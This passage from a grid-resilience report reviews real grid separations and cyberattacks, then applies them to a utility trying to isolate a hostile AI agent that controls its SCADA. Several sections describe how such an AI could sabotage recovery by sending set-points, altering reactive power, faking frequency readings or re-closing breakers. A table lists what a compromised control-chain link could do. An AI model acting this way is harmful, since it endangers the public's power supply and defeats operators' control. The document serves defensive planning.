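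The north-eastern island had a surplus of more than 10,000 MW, and its frequency reached 51.4 Hz, just below the 51.5 Hz limit. Wind farms that had disconnected because of the high frequency reconnected automatically while operators were trying to reduce output. Even so, operators rejoined the three areas in only 38 minutes.

The split on 8 January 2021 began at Ernestinovo, a substation in Croatia, where a protective relay separated two busbars. Power shifted to neighbouring lines and overloaded them. Modern Power Systems puts the first line trip at 14:04:48.9 and the complete split at 14:05:08.6, so operators had about 20 seconds to react. The north-western area was short of about 6,300 MW, but it was so large that its frequency fell only to 49.745 Hz (Bos, 2021, *The systems and processes worked correctly*). The south-eastern area had the matching surplus, and its frequency rose to about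 50.6 Hz.

Operators in France and Italy disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance. Balkan Green Energy News' *How BiH, Croatia, Serbia TSOs reconnected two grid regions of Continental Europe* (2021) puts the other losses at 233 MW. Operators reconnected the two areas after an hour. CEENERGYNEWS attributes the better outcome partly to lessons from 2006 and the European rules that followed.

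On 24 July 2021, the Iberian Peninsula's power grid separated from France's, probably because of a forest fire near the lines. ENTSO-E's *Outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021* (2021) records that Spain had been importing 2,500 MW. The frequency fell to 48.65 Hz on the peninsula and rose to only 50.06 Hz in the rest of continental Europe.

Relays on the peninsula disconnected more than 4,000 MW of customer demand, again more than the lost imports, because generators inside the island tripped too. ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency, stresses the need to keep generators on local distribution networks connected in its *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022). The report says the separation lasted about an hour, although ACER had earlier put it at just over 30 minutes.

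### Ohio in 2003 and South Australia in 2016

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio, where three heavily loaded lines sagged into trees within about 35 minutes. The alarm software in the local company's control room had failed earlier that afternoon, and its operators didn't realise their grid was failing. Shortly after 16:05 another line tripped, and within eight minutes the failure had spread across eight US states and Ontario. Many of the relays that opened lines had registered an overload as a short circuit, so the grid split where lines were overloaded.

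The north-east had been importing power, so when it broke away, about 3,700 MW of generation meant for it stayed on the other side. The frequency there rose to 60.3 Hz, against a normal 60, but that side had few further problems. The north-eastern side broke up into smaller pieces, most of which collapsed. About 50 million people lost power, some for up to four days.

Two areas kept power. One served about 5,700 MW of demand, mostly in western New York. It contained the large hydroelectric plants on the Niagara and St. Lawrence rivers and was still connected to Quebec. The other covered most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces. The joint US and Canadian inquiry found that islands survived where generation roughly matched demand. Nobody had planned the boundaries of these two areas, which happened to enclose enough power plants.

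South Australia's grid fared worse on 28 September 2016. Tornadoes brought down transmission lines, and the short circuits caused six brief drops in voltage within two minutes. Nine wind farms had a protection setting that limited how many such drops they would tolerate in a short time, so they cut their output by 456 MW in under seven seconds. The interconnector to Victoria overloaded as it made up the difference, then tripped, leaving South Australia short of about 900 MW, roughly half its demand.

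The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which investigated the event, had not known about the wind farms' setting. The frequency fell at more than 6 Hz per second, faster than load shedding was designed to handle, and all 850,000 customers lost power. Operators had restored most of the supply by midnight, but some customers in the north of the state waited almost two weeks for power.

The example company would also lose 900 MW if it opened its tie-lines. But its machines store about eight times as much energy as those in South Australia did, so its frequency would initially fall at only 0.94 Hz per second. Its load shedding would have a reasonable chance of working, as long as its power plants didn't share a hidden setting of this kind.

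### How the voltage rose in Spain

On 28 April 2025, the Iberian Peninsula separated from France again, and this time the island collapsed. In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), 49 experts from grid operators and regulators call it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage rises when lines and power plants feed in more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. Lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and absorb it when heavily loaded. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, or by having power plants absorb more.

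Shortly after noon, power flows between Spain and the rest of Europe began to oscillate. Operators reduced exports to France and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), connected 11 more lines inside Spain. These measures stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, because the oscillations had at first pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand.

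Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable power plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that with a power factor of 0.98, this cut alone removed about 100 Mvar (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power) of absorption. Some smaller solar and wind units disconnected as well. The rest happened in less than half a minute:

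- **12:32:57:** A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage on the power plants' side. The grid lost 355 MW of generation and 165 Mvar of absorption.
- **12:33:16:** Power plants producing 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17:** Another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces within about a second.
- **12:33:19:** Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
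- **12:33:20:** The connection to Morocco opened because the frequency was too low.
- **12:33:21:** Relays opened the alternating-current lines to France.
- **12:33:24:** The direct-current link to France tripped, and the grid collapsed.

Each disconnection reduced absorption, which raised the voltage and caused more disconnections. By the third group of disconnections, the voltage had passed 440 kV on a network designed for 400 kV. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, called this "more or less the point of no return", according to Eurasia Review's *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes*.

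The panel found no single cause. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, puts most of the blame on power plants in its report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). It says that conventional plants absorbed too little reactive power and that some renewable plants disconnected while the grid's voltage was still within the limits. The panel agrees with much of this but also criticises how the grid was run. It lists the hand-operated reactors and Spain's unusually wide voltage range among the causes. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, while some power plants only had to stay connected up to that same voltage, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The panel's account is probably fairer, since Red Eléctrica had its own conduct to defend and experts from unaffected countries led the panel.

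### Why the peninsula did not survive as an island

The peninsula's grid collapsed about two and a half seconds after the alternating-current lines to France opened. It had survived the same separation in July 2021, when it was importing 2,500 MW before the split. In 2025 it had been exporting until shortly before the collapse, which should have made the split easier to survive. But by the time the lines opened, it had lost so much generation that it was importing heavily, and its power plants were still disconnecting.

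Load shedding worked as designed but did not help enough. Red Eléctrica reports that relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at 49.5 Hz, another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz, and other customers from 49 Hz down. The lines then carried less power, which raised the voltage and caused more generators to trip. Load shedding can also disconnect solar generation in the same neighbourhoods as the customers, and the panel recommends changing the schemes to avoid this.

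The direct-current link made the shortage worse by continuing to send 1,000 MW to France while Spain's frequency fell. Operators had set it to that constant level during the oscillations. Anyone who plans to split a grid deliberately should therefore check what such links will do after the split.

More inertia would probably not have saved the island. Red Eléctrica says that inertia was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. The company has an interest in stressing this, but the panel also found in its own simulations that more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe. Faster voltage control could have helped. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts its reactive power automatically could have limited the rise in voltage in that time.

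### What the separation did for the rest of Europe

Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that France lost only about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear power plant. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Red Eléctrica concludes that the separation kept the collapse from spreading to the French grid and made it easier to restore power afterwards. This can't be tested directly, but it is plausible because the two sides were already out of step, and keeping them connected would have sent violent power swings through southern France.

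The relays at the border opened the lines automatically when the grids lost synchronism, and would have done so whatever had made the voltage rise. They could protect France in the same way if an AI caused such a collapse, provided the AI had not changed their settings first.

No comparable boundary existed inside Spain. Red Eléctrica says its protection system cannot confine such an incident to one part of the country, because the grid is too densely interconnected and the overvoltage relays can't be coordinated. Most of Spain's early losses were in the south-west, but the whole peninsula lost power.

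### What separated survival from collapse

The table gives the main areas on each side of each split. Frequencies are in Hz.

| Split | Area | Shortfall or surplus | Lowest or highest frequency | Customers cut off | Time until reconnection or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2003 | North-eastern US and Ontario | Short, by different amounts in each piece | Most pieces collapsed | About 50 million people | Up to four days |
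| | Rest of the Eastern Interconnection | About 3,700 MW too much | 60.3 | Few | Stayed up |
| 4 November 2006 | Western Europe | About 8,900 MW short | 49.0 | Over 15 million households | 38 minutes |
| | North-eastern area | Over 10,000 MW too much | 51.4 | Few or none | 38 minutes |
| | South-eastern area | Under 1,000 MW short | About 49.7 | Few or none | 38 minutes |
| 28 September 2016 | South Australia | About 900 MW short | Collapsed | 850,000 | Most by midnight |
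| 8 January 2021 | North-western Europe | About 6,300 MW short | 49.745 | 233 MW across both areas, plus 1,700 MW by contract | About an hour |
| | South-eastern Europe | About 6,300 MW too much | About 50.6 | Included above | About an hour |
| 24 July 2021 | Iberian Peninsula | 2,500 MW short at first | 48.65 | Over 4,000 MW | Half an hour to an hour |
| | Rest of continental Europe | 2,500 MW too much | 50.06 | None reported | Half an hour to an hour |
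| 28 April 2025 | Iberian Peninsula | Short, and growing | Collapsed | All customers | Up to 16 hours |
| | Rest of continental Europe | Lost its exports to the peninsula | No significant disturbance | About 7 MW in France | Stayed up |

The size of the imbalance relative to demand explains much of the pattern. Western Europe survived a 5% shortfall in 2006, while South Australia collapsed with about half its supply missing. The example company's 15% falls between the two. In July 2021 the Iberian Peninsula probably had a shortfall of around 8%, if its demand was close to the 31,538 MW that Digital Substation reports for Spain and Portugal in April 2025. It survived only by disconnecting many customers.

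The imbalance at the moment of a split can understate how much demand must be disconnected, because power plants often disconnect afterwards. Western Europe in 2006 and Iberia in July 2021 both had to disconnect far more demand than they had lost in imports. A company that prepared to shed exactly 900 MW of load would have no margin if one of its own plants tripped.

Inertia and load shedding depend on each other. In South Australia the frequency fell too fast for the load-shedding relays to work, so more inertia would have given them time. In Spain the relays had enough time, but disconnecting customers made the voltage problem worse. Voltage control therefore needs a separate check before a deliberate split. The example company would need to know how much reactive power its plants could absorb after the eight tie-lines opened, and how quickly, without help from the neighbouring grids.

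A good boundary makes all of this easier. In 2003, the western New York island had large hydroelectric plants close to its customers. The example company would apply the same principle if it left out the city on its edge. But the Pyrenees were the boundary in both Iberian separations, and the results were opposite. A good boundary is not enough if the island is already failing when the lines open.

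Six accidents are too few to measure how much each factor matters, especially since several factors changed at once. But they do support splitting early, while the plants inside the island are still running steadily. A company that opened its tie-lines only after its plants had started to disconnect would be closer to Spain's position in 2025 than in July 2021.

### Nothing inside these islands fought back

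In these cases, nothing inside the island deliberately worked against recovery. The wind farms that reconnected in north-eastern Europe in 2006 made the surplus worse, but they were following fixed settings that their owners could have changed. In South Australia, the hidden setting cut output once and had no further effect.

An AI could adapt to whatever the operators did. If the example company's agent could still send set-points after the split, it could wait until load shedding had steadied the frequency and then order another plant to reduce its output. Once staff had raised the output of the remaining plants, it could order those plants to produce too much. It could instead change how much reactive power the plants absorbed, if it had access to those settings. In Spain, a few small losses of absorption were enough to start the cascade, although the grid was already vulnerable.

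The successful recoveries also relied on trustworthy information. In January 2021, operators in several countries compared measurements and agreed on which lines to close. If an AI had falsified the frequency readings, they might have tried to reconnect two areas that were out of step, which can damage generators and trip the lines again. They needed an hour, which is a reasonable guide to reconnecting after a technical fault but probably too optimistic for an island with a hostile AI still inside.

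## How Ukraine and the Baltic states left the Russian grid

Ukraine and Moldova deliberately disconnected from a large synchronous grid in 2022, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did the same in 2025. The grid covered much of the former Soviet Union, and its frequency was controlled from Moscow. Each group of countries ran alone for a time and then joined the continental European grid.

### What Ukraine had prepared since 2017

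In 2005, Ukraine and the European Union first agreed to plan a grid connection. On 28 June 2017, grid operators from Ukraine, Moldova and continental Europe signed agreements listing the detailed technical requirements and security measures for connecting (Böttcher, Rydin Gorjão and colleagues, 2022, *Initial analysis of the impact of the Ukrainian power grid synchronization*). The requirements included new control-room software and hardware, according to PISM's *Synchronisation of Ukraine's and Moldova's Grids with the European Electricity System*. Energy Club's *Ukrainian power system is fully synchronised with the European power network ENTSO-E* puts investment in Ukraine's power lines, IT and cybersecurity at more than €700 million over six years, which probably includes some work done after the connection.

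Engineers also had to find out how the grid would behave. William Polen of the United States Energy Association describes this work in *Reflecting on Ukraine and Moldova’s European Network Synchronization One Year Later*. His staff and Ukrainian engineers built computer models of the grid, and in 2020 and 2021 they travelled to power plants to collect data that would make the models more accurate. ENTSO-E used the models in a study that ended in December 2021. The study found that the connection was feasible, but that Ukraine could destabilise the European grid under certain circumstances, a problem that was still unsolved when the war began.

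The remaining step was a live test, which Ukraine Business News' *Preparation for the synchronization of the Ukraine Power System* (2022) announced a week in advance. From 24 to 26 February, Ukraine and Moldova were to run as a single island and show that they could hold 50 Hz in different operating modes. They would then rejoin the Russian grid and connect permanently to Europe in 2023.

### Three weeks alone

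The Ukrainian grid operator, Ukrenergo, opened the breakers to Russia and Belarus in the early hours of 24 February 2022. Its chief executive, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, later recalled that many experts and politicians had thought this very dangerous, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Russia Sent Ukraine Racing Into the “Energy Eurozone”*. Russia invaded a few hours later, which ruled out rejoining the Russian grid. Scientific American's *How Ukraine Unplugged from Russia and Joined Europe’s Power Grid* puts the gap at four hours, while Kudrytskyi remembers three, according to Energy Club.

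The island had no neighbour to import from and could no longer rely on the Russian grid to support its voltage. Russian forces occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and damaged other plants, substations and lines. Operators also couldn't make full use of the Dnistrovska pumped-storage plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, because doing so might have upset the frequency and stability of the smaller grid, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Energy sector of Ukraine* (2022).

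Ukraine's demand for electricity fell by about a third as people fled the country. Suriya Jayanti, a former energy chief at the US embassy in Kyiv, told Scientific American that this was why the grid could run alone for so long. If demand in the example company's area fell by a third, from 6,000 to 4,000 MW, its shortfall of 900 MW would become a surplus of 1,100 MW, and the operators could simply turn plants down. An AI emergency would be unlikely to make so many people leave the region.

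### The emergency connection

Ukrenergo asked for an emergency connection on 27 February, and Moldova's operator did the same a day later. The continental European operators concluded on 11 March that the conditions were met and connected the Ukrainian and Moldovan grids to their own on 16 March. The EU's energy commissioner, Kadri Simson, called this "a year's work in two weeks".

ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe successful synchronisation with Ukraine and Moldova power systems* (2022) explains that grid operators saved time by adding safeguards of their own and monitoring the connection around the clock, rather than waiting for Ukraine to complete the list of measures from the 2017 project. Their list of risks included cybersecurity, a reasonable worry since hackers had cut off power to Ukrainian customers in 2015. The operators could take this shortcut only because the earlier studies existed.

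Ukraine could now import up to 2,000 MW, according to IEEE Spectrum. This was far too little to replace its power plants, but connecting to the much larger European grid also steadied Ukraine's frequency. Böttcher and colleagues compared frequency measurements from the four weeks before and the four weeks after the connection. Fluctuations in the European grid grew slightly, but the researchers judged the grid to be as stable as before. A month of data is too little to rule out the rare instability that the 2021 study had warned of.

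### Earlier tests in the Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania applied to join the continental grid in 2007 and took 18 years to make the switch, which Ukraine finished in a rush. *Baltic TSOs postpone the Baltics' power system isolated operation test*, a statement by the Latvian grid operator AST, lists a joint test separation from Russia in April 2002 that also included Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Estonia tested separating parts of its own network in 2006 and 2009.

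The three operators then planned to run their grids alone for 12 hours in June 2019. Russia announced a 72-hour test of its own in Kaliningrad, to end two weeks earlier, and had said that it might not consent to the Baltic test if its own went badly. The Baltic operators postponed their test. In *Baltic TSOs postpone the Baltics' power system isolated operation test* (2019), the head of Elering, the Estonian operator, explained that it wouldn't disconnect without Russian and Belarusian agreement and couldn't justify paying for extra generating capacity if Russia might cancel the test at the last moment.

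ERR News' *Desynchronisation of Baltic power grids to be tested in June 2019* describes the plan for such a test, which requires more than opening breakers. Operators would start more power plants than usual, keep more of their capacity in reserve, and limit the power flowing through the undersea direct-current links so that losing one would disturb the grid less.

Lithuania eventually went first, running its grid separately from 11:00 to 21:00 on 22 April 2023 with its own dispatchers controlling the frequency, according to LRT's *Lithuania completes electricity grid test*. Latvia and Estonia declined to take part because they weren't technically ready. Elering's *The Lithuanian isolated operation test did not cause any malfunctions* (2023) explains that the joint test would wait until the new equipment was in place.

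### New lines, condensers and control systems

That equipment included more than 500 kilometres of new or rebuilt high-voltage lines. The Baltic states already had direct-current links to Finland, Sweden and Poland, but they needed an alternating-current connection to share Europe's frequency. They converted the LitPol Link between Lithuania and Poland to provide it.

When they left the Russian grid, the three countries also lost the inertia of its power plants. They replaced some of it with synchronous condensers, which supply inertia without generating power. A synchronous condenser is essentially a huge electric motor that drives nothing. The grid keeps it spinning, and when the frequency falls, the machine slows down and gives back some of its energy. It can also supply or absorb reactive power, and it raises the current during a short circuit so that protective relays can detect the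 fault. The one near Vilnius weighs more than 460 tonnes, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Energy independence secured*.

The Baltic states planned to install nine condensers, three per country, and each set of three supplies at least 5,700 megawatt-seconds of inertia, according to the Latvian operator's figures in *Baltic Power Systems Synchronisation with Continental Europe* (Kutjuns, 2025). AST's *Early Completion of Works in Līksna* reports that Latvia's three cost €114 million. If the example company bought three like them, its stored energy would rise from 24,000 to 29,700 megawatt-seconds. After losing 900 MW of imports, its frequency would then fall at 0.76 Hz per second instead of 0.94. That is a modest gain for the money, but each Latvian machine also provides 100 Mvar of reactive power, which helps control voltage. Better voltage control might have helped Spain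 in 2025.

The operators also needed control systems, because Moscow had balanced the whole grid. Each country installed load-frequency control, software that measures the frequency and signals plants to raise or lower their output. Lithuania added 200 MW of batteries as an instant reserve. The Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Testing of the 200 MW battery storage system has begun* puts their cost at €109 million.

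In 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the three governments moved the date up from the end of 2025 to February 2025. When that month came, all three countries had load-frequency control, but only six of the nine condensers were running, and about 70% of the other critical IT and infrastructure projects were complete.

### 8 and 9 February 2025, hour by hour

The Baltic grid operators notified Russia and Belarus in mid-2024 that they would let their common grid agreement expire on 7 February 2025. They had stopped buying Russian electricity in 2022. LRT's *Baltics disconnect from Russian power grid, start isolated operation* (2025) reports that only one of Lithuania's 11 lines to Belarus and three of its six to Kaliningrad were still operating.

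The table shows the sequence in local time. UNN's *Baltic states officially disconnected from the Russian energy system* gives the disconnection times. The afternoon figures come from AST's *Baltic System Operators Conduct Planned Frequency Stability Tests* and *Frequency stability tests in the Baltic countries have been successful*. ENTSO-E (2025) gives the time of the connection to Europe.

| Time | Event |
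|---|---|
| 7 February, 23:59 | The agreement with Russia and Belarus expires |
| 8 February, about 6:40 | Lithuania starts to open its lines to Kaliningrad, one every 10 to 15 minutes |
| About 7:30 | Lithuania opens its last line to Belarus |
| About 8:00 | Latvia disconnects from Russia |
| 9:09 | Estonia disconnects from Russia, and the three countries become an island |
| 13:00 | Frequency tests are under way, with demand at about 3,600 MW and generation at about 3,300 MW |
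| By 18:00 | The frequency tests are over; generation over the past hour was about 3,200 MW and demand about 3,400 MW |
| 9 February, morning | Operators test the voltage on the 330 kV network |
| 14:05 | The island joins the continental European grid through Poland |

The final separation caused little disturbance. Kutjuns records demand of 3,285 MW and generation of 3,281 MW at 9:09, so the island began almost perfectly balanced. It also had 30,742 megawatt-seconds of inertia, more than twice as much per megawatt of demand as the example company. If all six condensers were running, they provided over a third of that inertia.

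During the frequency tests, operators switched generators on and off and watched how the frequency responded. A unit at Lithuania's Elektrėnai power plant then disconnected unexpectedly. The island withstood that too, and customers noticed nothing.

The Baltic states had to control their own frequency for nearly 29 hours, but the direct-current links to Finland, Sweden and Poland stayed in service and could make up the difference between generation and demand.

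Russia cooperated throughout. Rokas Masiulis, head of the Lithuanian operator Litgrid, said that the two sides had signed a protocol for the disconnection and that the Russians called that morning to ask whether they could start early (Balachuk and Krychkovska, 2025, *Lithuania and Latvia disconnected from Russian power grid, LRT says*). Russia had reasons to cooperate. Kaliningrad was also about to become a power island, and Russia had built four gas-fired plants and run several tests to prepare it. Masiulis also said that within a shared grid "you cannot harm the other without harming yourself" (The Moscow Times, 2025, *Baltic Nations Switch Off Russian Power Grid*).

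### What it cost

The Estonian Competition Authority's *Synchronisation of the Baltic States’ electricity system with continental Europe* puts the grid operators' investment in the Baltic states and Poland at about €1.6 billion, of which Estonia's share was €298 million. EU grants of more than €1.23 billion covered 75% of the investment, according to the Council of the European Union's *Successful synchronisation of the Baltic electricity systems* (2025). Kutjuns reports that the same EU fund provided €1.7 billion for all phases of the project, which may include later work such as a second line to Poland.

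Staying ready to run alone costs money every year. The Baltic operators now have to secure their own frequency reserves, and OSW's *Baltic de-risking* (2025) noted soon after the switch that trade in these reserves had grown. Estonia also collects a charge that pays power plants to stay ready in case the country loses its connection to Europe. Daily Baltic's *Elering changes cut average household bill by less than one euro* (2026) reports that the charge will fall from 0.94 to 0.54 cents per kilowatt-hour in January 2027, which will reduce the monthly charge for a household using 250 kilowatt-hours from €2.35 to €1.35. The charge is falling mainly because the plants at Narva have been selling more electricity at high market prices and need less support.

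Electricity prices have both risen and fallen. Estonia's average was €59 per megawatt-hour in August 2026, down from €77.30 a year earlier. Daily Baltic's *Gas prices may keep Estonian electricity costs rising* (2026) attributes the drop partly to new batteries in Estonia. The batteries won so many reserve contracts in the Baltic market that less capacity was left for trade with Latvia, and Estonia's price followed Finland's more often.

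Prices then jumped, averaging €199 in Estonia, €295 in Lithuania and €304 in Latvia in the first 11 days of November 2026, against €71 in Finland. Daily Baltic's *Outages and costly Central European power push Baltic prices higher* (2026) attributes this to plant maintenance and high prices in Central Europe, so the figures are weak evidence of how leaving the Russian grid affected prices. A clearer drawback of leaving is that only part of the LitPol Link's capacity is available for trade, because the link now mainly keeps the Baltic states synchronised.

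### One line to Poland and several cables under the sea

The Baltic states' only synchronous connection to Europe is still a single double-circuit route through Poland. If it fails, their grid will unexpectedly become an island again. Kakol, Kosmecki and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Challenges Related to the Synchronization Process*, found that this limits how much power the countries can safely exchange with their neighbours, because a larger exchange would leave a larger imbalance after a sudden separation. They calculated a minimum level of inertia and recommended measures for running as an island for a long time. The second line to Poland, with a capacity of 700 MW, should follow in 2030.

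An unplanned island would depend heavily on the undersea links, which have proved vulnerable. The Baltic governments named damage to EstLink, the power connection between Estonia and Finland, and to the Balticconnector gas pipeline as serious concerns in their note to the Council. NATO began a mission in January 2025 to protect cables and pipelines in the Baltic Sea. The Polish and Lithuanian operators had planned to run the second line to Poland under the sea, but decided to build it on land because of rising costs and the danger of sabotage.

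### What carries over to an AI emergency

Ukraine ran its grid alone for three weeks while under attack, which is the best evidence that a whole country can do so. The Baltic case shows that a well-prepared separation can happen almost unnoticed. But both were electrical separations, and neither shows how well an isolated grid would run if staff had to cut its data links at the same time. The Baltic operators coordinated the frequency between three control centres, which would have been very hard without those links.

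In both cases, operators also trusted their own control systems. Russian forces could bombard Ukraine's power plants, but they weren't sending orders from Ukrenergo's control room. An AI that had taken over load-frequency control could send such orders while the operators assumed the software was steadying the grid. The Baltic states spent years installing load-frequency control software because a modern power island needs it. The example company could not switch it off and expect a few people with telephones to react as quickly.

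Disconnecting from an attacker's grid may also remove a reason for the attacker to show restraint. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that once Ukraine's grid was separate, Russia could attack it without risking a blackout at home. Similarly, an AI running in a data centre on a neighbouring grid might avoid attacking while the two grids were connected, to protect its own electricity supply, and separating them would remove that reason. This is speculative, since the AI might have backup power or copies elsewhere.

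With four hours' notice, the example company could still copy the most useful feature of the Baltic separation, balancing the grid before opening the last line. It could start any spare plants that were ready to run, then disconnect customers in an orderly way until its imports had fallen from 900 to 50 MW. When it opened the eight tie-lines, the frequency would initially fall at only about 0.05 Hz per second, which ordinary reserves could handle. Some customers would still lose power, but staff could spare the hospitals and rotate the outages among the rest.

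Balancing the grid before opening the lines works only if staff have already stopped the agent from changing the plants' set-points. If they can't, waiting might be worse than opening the lines while they still carry 900 MW.

Four hours is far too short for most of the other preparations. Condensers take years to plan and build. Engineers need months to collect plant data and find out whether an island would be stable, and Ukraine still had one such problem unsolved after five years. Relays set for a large grid may behave badly in a small one, and dispatchers who have never controlled the frequency alone would have to learn how during the emergency.

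The neighbours would also have little time to prepare. Losing a customer for 900 MW would leave them with a sudden surplus of power, and they might not believe that the AI was dangerous. In 2019 Elering refused to separate for even 12 hours without its neighbours' agreement. In an emergency it might have to separate without their consent, but an agreement signed in advance could at least settle who calls whom and which breakers each side opens.

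Ukraine's experience suggests planning for a much longer isolation than intended. Ukrenergo expected to run alone for three days but did so for about three weeks, because Russia, whose grid it had planned to rejoin, had invaded. The example company could be in the same position if the AI had spread to its neighbours' control rooms, and unlike Ukrenergo, it would have no second grid to join.

Ukraine was lucky to have already disconnected for a test when the invasion began, but it had deliberately prepared for that test. The example company can create some of the same readiness by running a test like Lithuania's in 2023, which lasted ten hours on a day Lithuania chose, when it could still reconnect to the neighbouring grids if something went wrong.

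## Whether the switches work without the computers the AI may control

The Baltic operators could rely on their own control systems when they opened the last lines to Russia. The example company might not be able to, because if its agent has taken over SCADA, an operator's order to open a tie-line has to pass through computers that the agent controls.

### From the order to the breaker

To open a tie-line, an operator selects a breaker on the screen and clicks. The SCADA server sends the command to the substation over fibre, radio or a rented line. A small computer there passes it to a digital relay or straight to the breaker's control circuit. Current from the substation's battery then flows through the trip coil, an electromagnet that releases a latch, and in many breakers a charged spring pulls the contacts apart. The breaker's new position is sent back to the screen along the same route,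 so an AI anywhere on that route could block the command and still report that the tie-line is open.

| Link | What an AI in control of it could do | A path that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's screen | Lock the operators out or show false positions | A call to staff at the substation |
| SCADA server | Drop the order, or close the breaker again later | The same call |
| Telecommunications link | Block or delay orders and readings | Company-owned radio, satellite phone |
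| Substation computer | Ignore the order or report a false position | A hand switch wired directly to the breaker |
| Digital relay | Fail to trip on a fault, or trip without one | A separate relay, or the same hand switch |
| Breaker | Little directly, but it could order the breaker to close | A mechanical release on the breaker itself |
| Battery | Let it run down, if the charger is on the network | The mechanical release, or a portable charger |

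Digital relays need the closest check because they depend on software. In older relays, current from the line, scaled down by a transformer, turned a disc or pulled on a piece of iron until a contact closed, and someone had to stand in front of the relay to change its setting. A digital relay measures the current and voltage many times a second and runs a program to decide whether to trip. It can replace a whole panel of older devices and also carry out the control room's orders, but in many substations engineers can change its settings over the network. In some newer substations, even the hand switch is a button on the relay, so it depends on the same program. The company would have to check the wiring at each of its five substations to find out whether this is the case there.

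Opening the breaker isn't enough if the agent can close it again. Many substations have a switch that blocks remote commands, though this too may exist only in software. Staff can keep the circuit open more reliably by also opening the disconnector next to the breaker, which leaves a visible gap, and locking it open by hand. They must open the breaker first, because a disconnector can't safely interrupt a large current.

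The company's neighbours can also disconnect the tie-lines, since each line has a breaker at both ends and the neighbours can open theirs from their own control rooms. If the company phones them, they might separate the grids faster than any crew could, provided that the agent hasn't got into those control rooms too.

The neighbours can also help confirm the cut, since their own instruments should show no current on the lines. If the frequency at the company's plants drifts away from the neighbours', the two grids have separated. In a study by FERC (2017), the US energy regulator, grid operators explained that without SCADA they would get the frequency by telephone from power plants, which measure it themselves.

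### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reports that operators at two of the companies saw their cursors moving by themselves, and that at the third the intruders sent commands from their own computer. The intruders also changed passwords to keep the operators from logging back in, according to *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016).

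Getting the workstations back would not have solved the problem, because the intruders had also corrupted the devices that translate messages between the control network and the substation equipment. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training organisation, calls this "blowing the bridges". The intruders also scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

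The companies took their SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to the substations, where they restored power by hand in about six hours. Idaho National Laboratory says more than 50 substations were affected. Over two months later, the companies were still running the substations by hand because they couldn't operate the breakers remotely.

This is good evidence that breakers can still work when the computers above them don't. But the engineers were reconnecting customers to a grid that was otherwise running normally, and other operators were keeping its frequency steady. The example company would have to work its substations by hand while balancing an island that is 900 MW short of power.

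*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), by the US government's response team ICS-CERT, advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This advice also fits an AI that has gone out of control. A plan that assumes SCADA has merely stopped would be too optimistic, because an AI controlling it could close a breaker again after operators had opened it.

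### Poland, December 2025

E-ISAC and SANS warned that the next attackers might go deeper, into controllers and their safety settings. Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland through the substations that connect them to the grid. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, describes how they damaged the substation computers and other communications equipment. At two sites they went deeper and deleted files that protective relays needed, and the relays shut down and would not restart.

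The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. The national grid remained stable, and CERT Polska says it would have been even if all 30 farms had stopped.

This result is encouraging for a company that has to cut its own data links, because wind and solar farms may keep supplying power without those links. But the same farms would be a problem in an island with too much power. On the night the example company had a 900 MW surplus, operators could not have reduced the output of such farms remotely. Someone would have had to drive to each site, since these substations normally have no staff.

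The same intruders also got into a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs their route, which shows how a backup link can fail to be independent. Many wind farms and power plants communicate with their distribution company over a private mobile network, separate from the public internet. In the network the intruders used, any connected device could contact any other. They entered it from a wind farm and crossed to the plant's control network, where they stopped a steam turbine and locked the controllers with a password.

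Staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups about half an hour after the attack, while the intruders were still in the network. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The plant had at first blamed a contractor's mistake. An AI's interference could also be mistaken for an ordinary error, which would delay any decision to send out crews.

CERT Polska advises companies to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet unless they can control and check its settings. The example company shouldn't count a mobile link to its substations as an independent path just because it uses a different cable and supplier.

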